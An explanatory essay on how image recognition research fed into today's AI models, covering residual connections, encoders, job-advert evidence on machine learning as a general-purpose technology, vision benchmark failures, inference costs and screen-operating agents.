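A neural network consists of layers, each transforming the previous layer's output. AlexNet had eight. Adding many more should have helped, but very deep networks were hard to train. Training sends a correction signal backwards through the layers, and if each layer passes on 90% of it, only about 0.003% is left after a hundred layers.

ResNet, which won the 2015 contest, had 152 layers. It came from the Microsoft team whose earlier network had been the first to score below the human error rate. The team added a residual connection, which carries a layer's input *x* around the layer and adds it to the result:

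output = *x* + *F*(*x*)

Here *F*(*x*) is what the layer computes. The layer only has to learn a correction to its input, and the training signal can travel back through the addition without shrinking.

Residual connections are the most direct link between image recognition and today's AI models. Large language models are built from transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation, with a residual connection around every layer. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) calls these connections central to training deep networks, and *ANCRe* (2026) notes that they spread first in computer vision and have changed little in language models since.

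Other researchers were close to the idea behind ResNet. Highway networks, published seven months earlier, also let a layer's input bypass the layer, but through an adjustable gate. Networks for speech and text had used a similar additive path since 1997. ResNet's version may itself be replaced. Moonshot's Kimi team has swapped its fixed sum for a weighted mix of the outputs of earlier layers, with weights learned in training.

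### Encoders for pictures and sound

A language model works on lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text. To handle a photograph or a recording, it usually needs an encoder, a network that turns the input into similar lists. OpenAI trained an image encoder, CLIP, on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. The network learned to produce similar numbers for a picture and its caption, and different numbers for a picture and another picture's caption.

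LLaVA, a research model from 2023, joins CLIP's image encoder to an existing language model through a small connecting layer. Training the combined model took about a day on eight graphics chips. Alibaba's Qwen-Audio took its sound encoder from Whisper, a speech recognition model. Both of these openly published models therefore contain a component that came from perception research. The makers of the leading closed models publish much less about their design.

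But language models became useful without encoders. GPT-3 and the first version of ChatGPT handled only text. Image recognition also borrowed from language research. In 2020, Google researchers applied the transformer to images by cutting each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and treating the squares like words. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 squares.

### Is machine learning a general-purpose technology?

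Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, were already calling machine learning a general-purpose technology, partly because of its results in image and speech recognition. They accepted that its economic effects were still small. Researchers usually check such a claim after a few decades, as historians did with steam.

Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022), in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, looked for earlier signs in 202 million American job adverts from January 2010 to October 2019. They compared 21 technologies that the research firm Gartner had listed as emerging, and turned the three criteria into four measures:

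- **Wide use:** how evenly adverts that mention the technology are spread across industries. The Gini coefficient measures this, from 0 for a perfectly even spread to 1 if all the adverts are in one industry.
- **Continued improvement:** the number of adverts for research jobs, and their share of all adverts for the technology.
- **Invention in the sectors that use it:** how evenly the research adverts are spread across industries.

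Six of the technologies kept appearing in the same adverts: machine learning, data science, data mining, big data, business intelligence and natural language processing. Goldfarb and colleagues let machine learning stand for this cluster, which left 16 technologies to rank. These are the results for 2019, with ranks in brackets:

| | Spread of adverts (Gini) | Research adverts | Research share | Spread of research adverts (Gini) |
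|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.65 (5th) | 19,772 (1st) | 13.0% (4th) | 0.60 (1st) |
| Cloud computing | 0.62 (3rd) | 11,274 (2nd) | 1.9% (13th) | 0.63 (2nd) |
| Robotics | 0.57 (2nd) | 6,405 (3rd) | 6.1% (7th) | 0.64 (3rd) |
| Telecommunications | 0.55 (1st) | 6,354 (4th) | 1.6% (14th) | 0.74 (5th) |
| CRISPR (gene editing) | 0.95 (15th) | 2,609 (5th) | 71.1% (1st) | 0.90 (11th) |

Only machine learning ranks near the top on every measure. It beats telecommunications, which other economists had already classed as a general-purpose technology, on three of the four. The measures also predicted how many patents a technology would have five years later better than past patents alone did. In 2010, however, machine learning appeared in just 7,255 adverts, concentrated in a few industries, and would not have stood out.

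The method ranks technologies but sets no threshold, so the best of the 16 candidates could still fall short. Adverts for research jobs are also an imperfect sign that a technology is improving, since a biologist may use machine learning without improving it. The most important limitation here is that image recognition was not among the 21 technologies. A machine learning specialist may be hired to set prices or choose advertisements, so the result supports the case for machine learning but provides little evidence about perception alone.

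Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2022) did count image recognition as an AI skill in a related study, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*. They found that American job adverts listing AI skills rose quickly from 2010 and faster still around 2015–16, when the parity announcements began. Workplaces whose tasks suited AI then hired fewer people for non-AI jobs. But the researchers could not detect any effect on employment or wages across whole industries or occupations up to 2018.

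Nobody seems to have repeated all four measures with data from 2024 or later, but newer evidence exists on each criterion. Esposito and Zhang report that 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for work by the second quarter of 2026, and that 24% of businesses with employees used some form of AI by October. Lightcast's *The Generative AI Job Market* reports that nine times as many adverts for non-IT jobs listed generative AI skills in 2024 as in 2022, though from a very low base. An OECD review by Calvino, Haerle and Liu (2025), *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, concludes that generative AI appears to meet all three criteria, but productivity gains may take time.

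Invention in other sectors is the criterion that matters most for long-run growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with the light bulb, which raised productivity as it spread but stopped adding to growth once everyone had it. A general-purpose technology keeps adding to growth because people keep inventing things with it. Patents from 1980 to 2019 offer some support that AI meets this criterion. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) finds that AI increasingly spread as part of other inventions, such as robots. Most of this newer evidence concerns generative AI or AI in general, so it does not show that image recognition would meet the criteria by itself.

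### What general models still misperceive

Some perception is now close to solved. Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested six general-purpose models on 55 sets of visual tasks in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the best of the six on every task below:

| Score out of 100 | GPT-6 Astra | People | Specialist or earlier software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in pictures | 98.1 | 98.0 | – |
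| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.3 | – |
| Finding objects in crowded pictures | 89.1 | – | 78.4 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 | – |
| General visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 | 61.1 |
| Locating things in satellite images | 26.4 | – | 75.5 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 | 57.1 |

The models interpret pictures well but are worse at measuring or reproducing them exactly. When GPT-6 Astra and its companion image model brightened a dark photograph of a bowling alley, they turned four pins into five and changed the text on a banner. In tissue samples, GPT-6 Astra could often find and outline a cell nucleus but not name its type, which is what a pathologist needs to know.

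Rasheed and colleagues deliberately chose hard tests, and scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.7 for counting in their study but 27.5 in Su, Lin and colleagues' *HumanSightBench* (2026), even with three tries per question. Three people had answered every question in that test correctly, and Su and colleagues had then removed the questions that models had mastered. Their scores therefore show that models still fail on some questions that look easy, but not how often a user will encounter such failures. Photographs are also harder for models than tidy diagrams. In *MarrBench* (2026), a set of classic vision tasks, the best of ten models scored 65.2 out of 100 overall but 40.8 on the tasks with real images.

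*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured reliability on 544 elementary questions, in groups of four similar ones. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. Individual people got 90.8% on the original question in each group, even though the test only included questions that at least three out of four people could answer. When a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, the average success rate was 85.8%. If errors were independent, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster on particular questions, so asking again often gives the same wrong answer.

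Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but this is less lopsided than it sounds because 58% of the questions included a picture. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) has stronger evidence that perception is the weak step. It attributed 53% of 8,573 failures on visual reasoning tasks to perception, 41% to wrong guesses about things not directly visible, and 5% to abstract reasoning. With the old voice assistants, by contrast, the weak step was usually understanding the request.

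People solve many visual problems by looking back and forth, for example to trace a line through a tangle. In July 2026, *An Exam for Active Observers* reported that three people averaged 96.1% on such tasks, while the best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%. Newer models may do better. On MMAU, a 2024 test of questions about speech, music and everyday noises, people got about 82% and the best model about 53%, but the models tested are now several generations old.

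### A visual check without a new model

A shared, general-purpose model could cost far less than a custom system for the small bakery that wanted software to check its flour. A system of its own would have cost at least $723,000 over five years, for a check worth about $14,000 a year. With a general-purpose model, the baker can photograph the flour and describe in ordinary words what spoiled flour looks like. Developers charge by the amount of input and output. If one photograph and a short answer cost half a cent, checking 200 photographs a day, 300 days a year, would cost $300 a year.

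The bakery still has to install a camera, connect it to its other systems and deal with the flour the model flags. It also has to test whether the model is accurate enough, which is slow because faults are rare. If one photograph in 200 shows spoiled flour, collecting 100 spoiled examples takes 20,000 photographs, or 100 working days. A new version of the model may behave differently, so the bakery would have to repeat the test. The system would still save too little time for the owner to cut a job.

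For large volumes, a specialised system is far cheaper. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that it would cost 34 cents to process 50 million pictures. A general-purpose model, at half a cent per picture, is more than 700,000 times as expensive. At that price, the bakery's $723,000 would pay for about 145 million pictures, or 80,000 a day for five years, and a firm with more pictures than that should consider building its own system. Processing the pictures from one camera on each of Waymo's Californian cars for three months would cost about $400 million, more than the revenue of the whole Alphabet division that includes Waymo. A car also can't wait the several seconds a general-purpose model takes to answer.

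Difficult pictures can also cost more to analyse. Rasheed and colleagues found that letting GPT-6 Astra reason for longer raised the cost by up to 13 times, sometimes for a small gain. Giving it tools raised the cost by only 4 to 20%. They suggest having the general model interpret the user's request and call specialised software for exact measurements.

### Software that operates other software

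Once a model can read a screen, it can use programs designed for people. The model receives a screenshot and outputs a position to click or text to type, then gets a new screenshot and continues until the task is finished. This matters because much office software has no convenient way for another program to control it, and connecting two such systems used to require a programmer.

Progress has been fast. A model with this ability that Anthropic released in October 2024 completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test that uses ordinary desktop programs. People completed about 72%. A later Anthropic model reached 61% in September 2025, and in March 2026 OpenAI reported 75% for GPT-5.4 on a revised version of the test.

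Perception errors still add up over a long task. Rasheed and colleagues' tests include finding a described button in a crowded screenshot of professional software. GPT-6 Astra scored 93.1 on finding described objects in general, and people scored about 96. If an agent hit the right target 93.1% of the time, it would make ten clicks without a miss only 49% of the time. If it noticed and corrected nine out of ten misses, it would make ten clicks without an uncorrected miss 93% of the time. Most buttons are easier to find than those in the test, but some clicks, such as one that sends a payment, cannot be undone.

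Being able to read the screen also removes only the technical barrier. A site's owner can still block an agent, as Amazon did with Meta's. A company that gives an agent access to its accounts still has to decide what the agent may do without asking and who pays for its mistakes.

### How much credit does perception deserve?

Esposito and Zhang treat image recognition as a stage in a larger change. In their timeline, AlexNet is the breakthrough, like the first microprocessor, GPT-2 is the first usable product, and ChatGPT is the version that everyone adopts. The technical history supports this reading, because the chips, the residual connections and several of the people came from perception research. But GPT-2 counts as the first usable product only if language is what matters, since companies were selling speech and image recognition years before it appeared in 2019.

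The opposing view is that perception gets credit that belongs to language models. The transformer was developed for machine translation, and ChatGPT attracted its first hundred million users before it could process images or audio. Even in products that start with perception, such as medical scribes and the new Siri, much of the recent improvement came from the language model.

One way to estimate how much credit image research deserves is to ask how much later general-purpose models would have arrived without it. If these models eventually add 1% to output each year, and AlexNet and ResNet brought them forward by two years, image research deserves credit for only two years of that gain, or 2% of one year's output. That would still equal at least ten years of what American firms could gain by building their own systems for visual checks. The 1% and the two years are both guesses, and the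 delay may have been shorter because other researchers were close behind on graphics chips and residual connections.

Under the three criteria, the method of training neural networks on large amounts of data is a better candidate for a general-purpose technology than perception, which is one of its early uses. Goldfarb and colleagues point out that electricity's early uses were mainly street lighting and street railways, and that most of the productivity growth came from later inventions.
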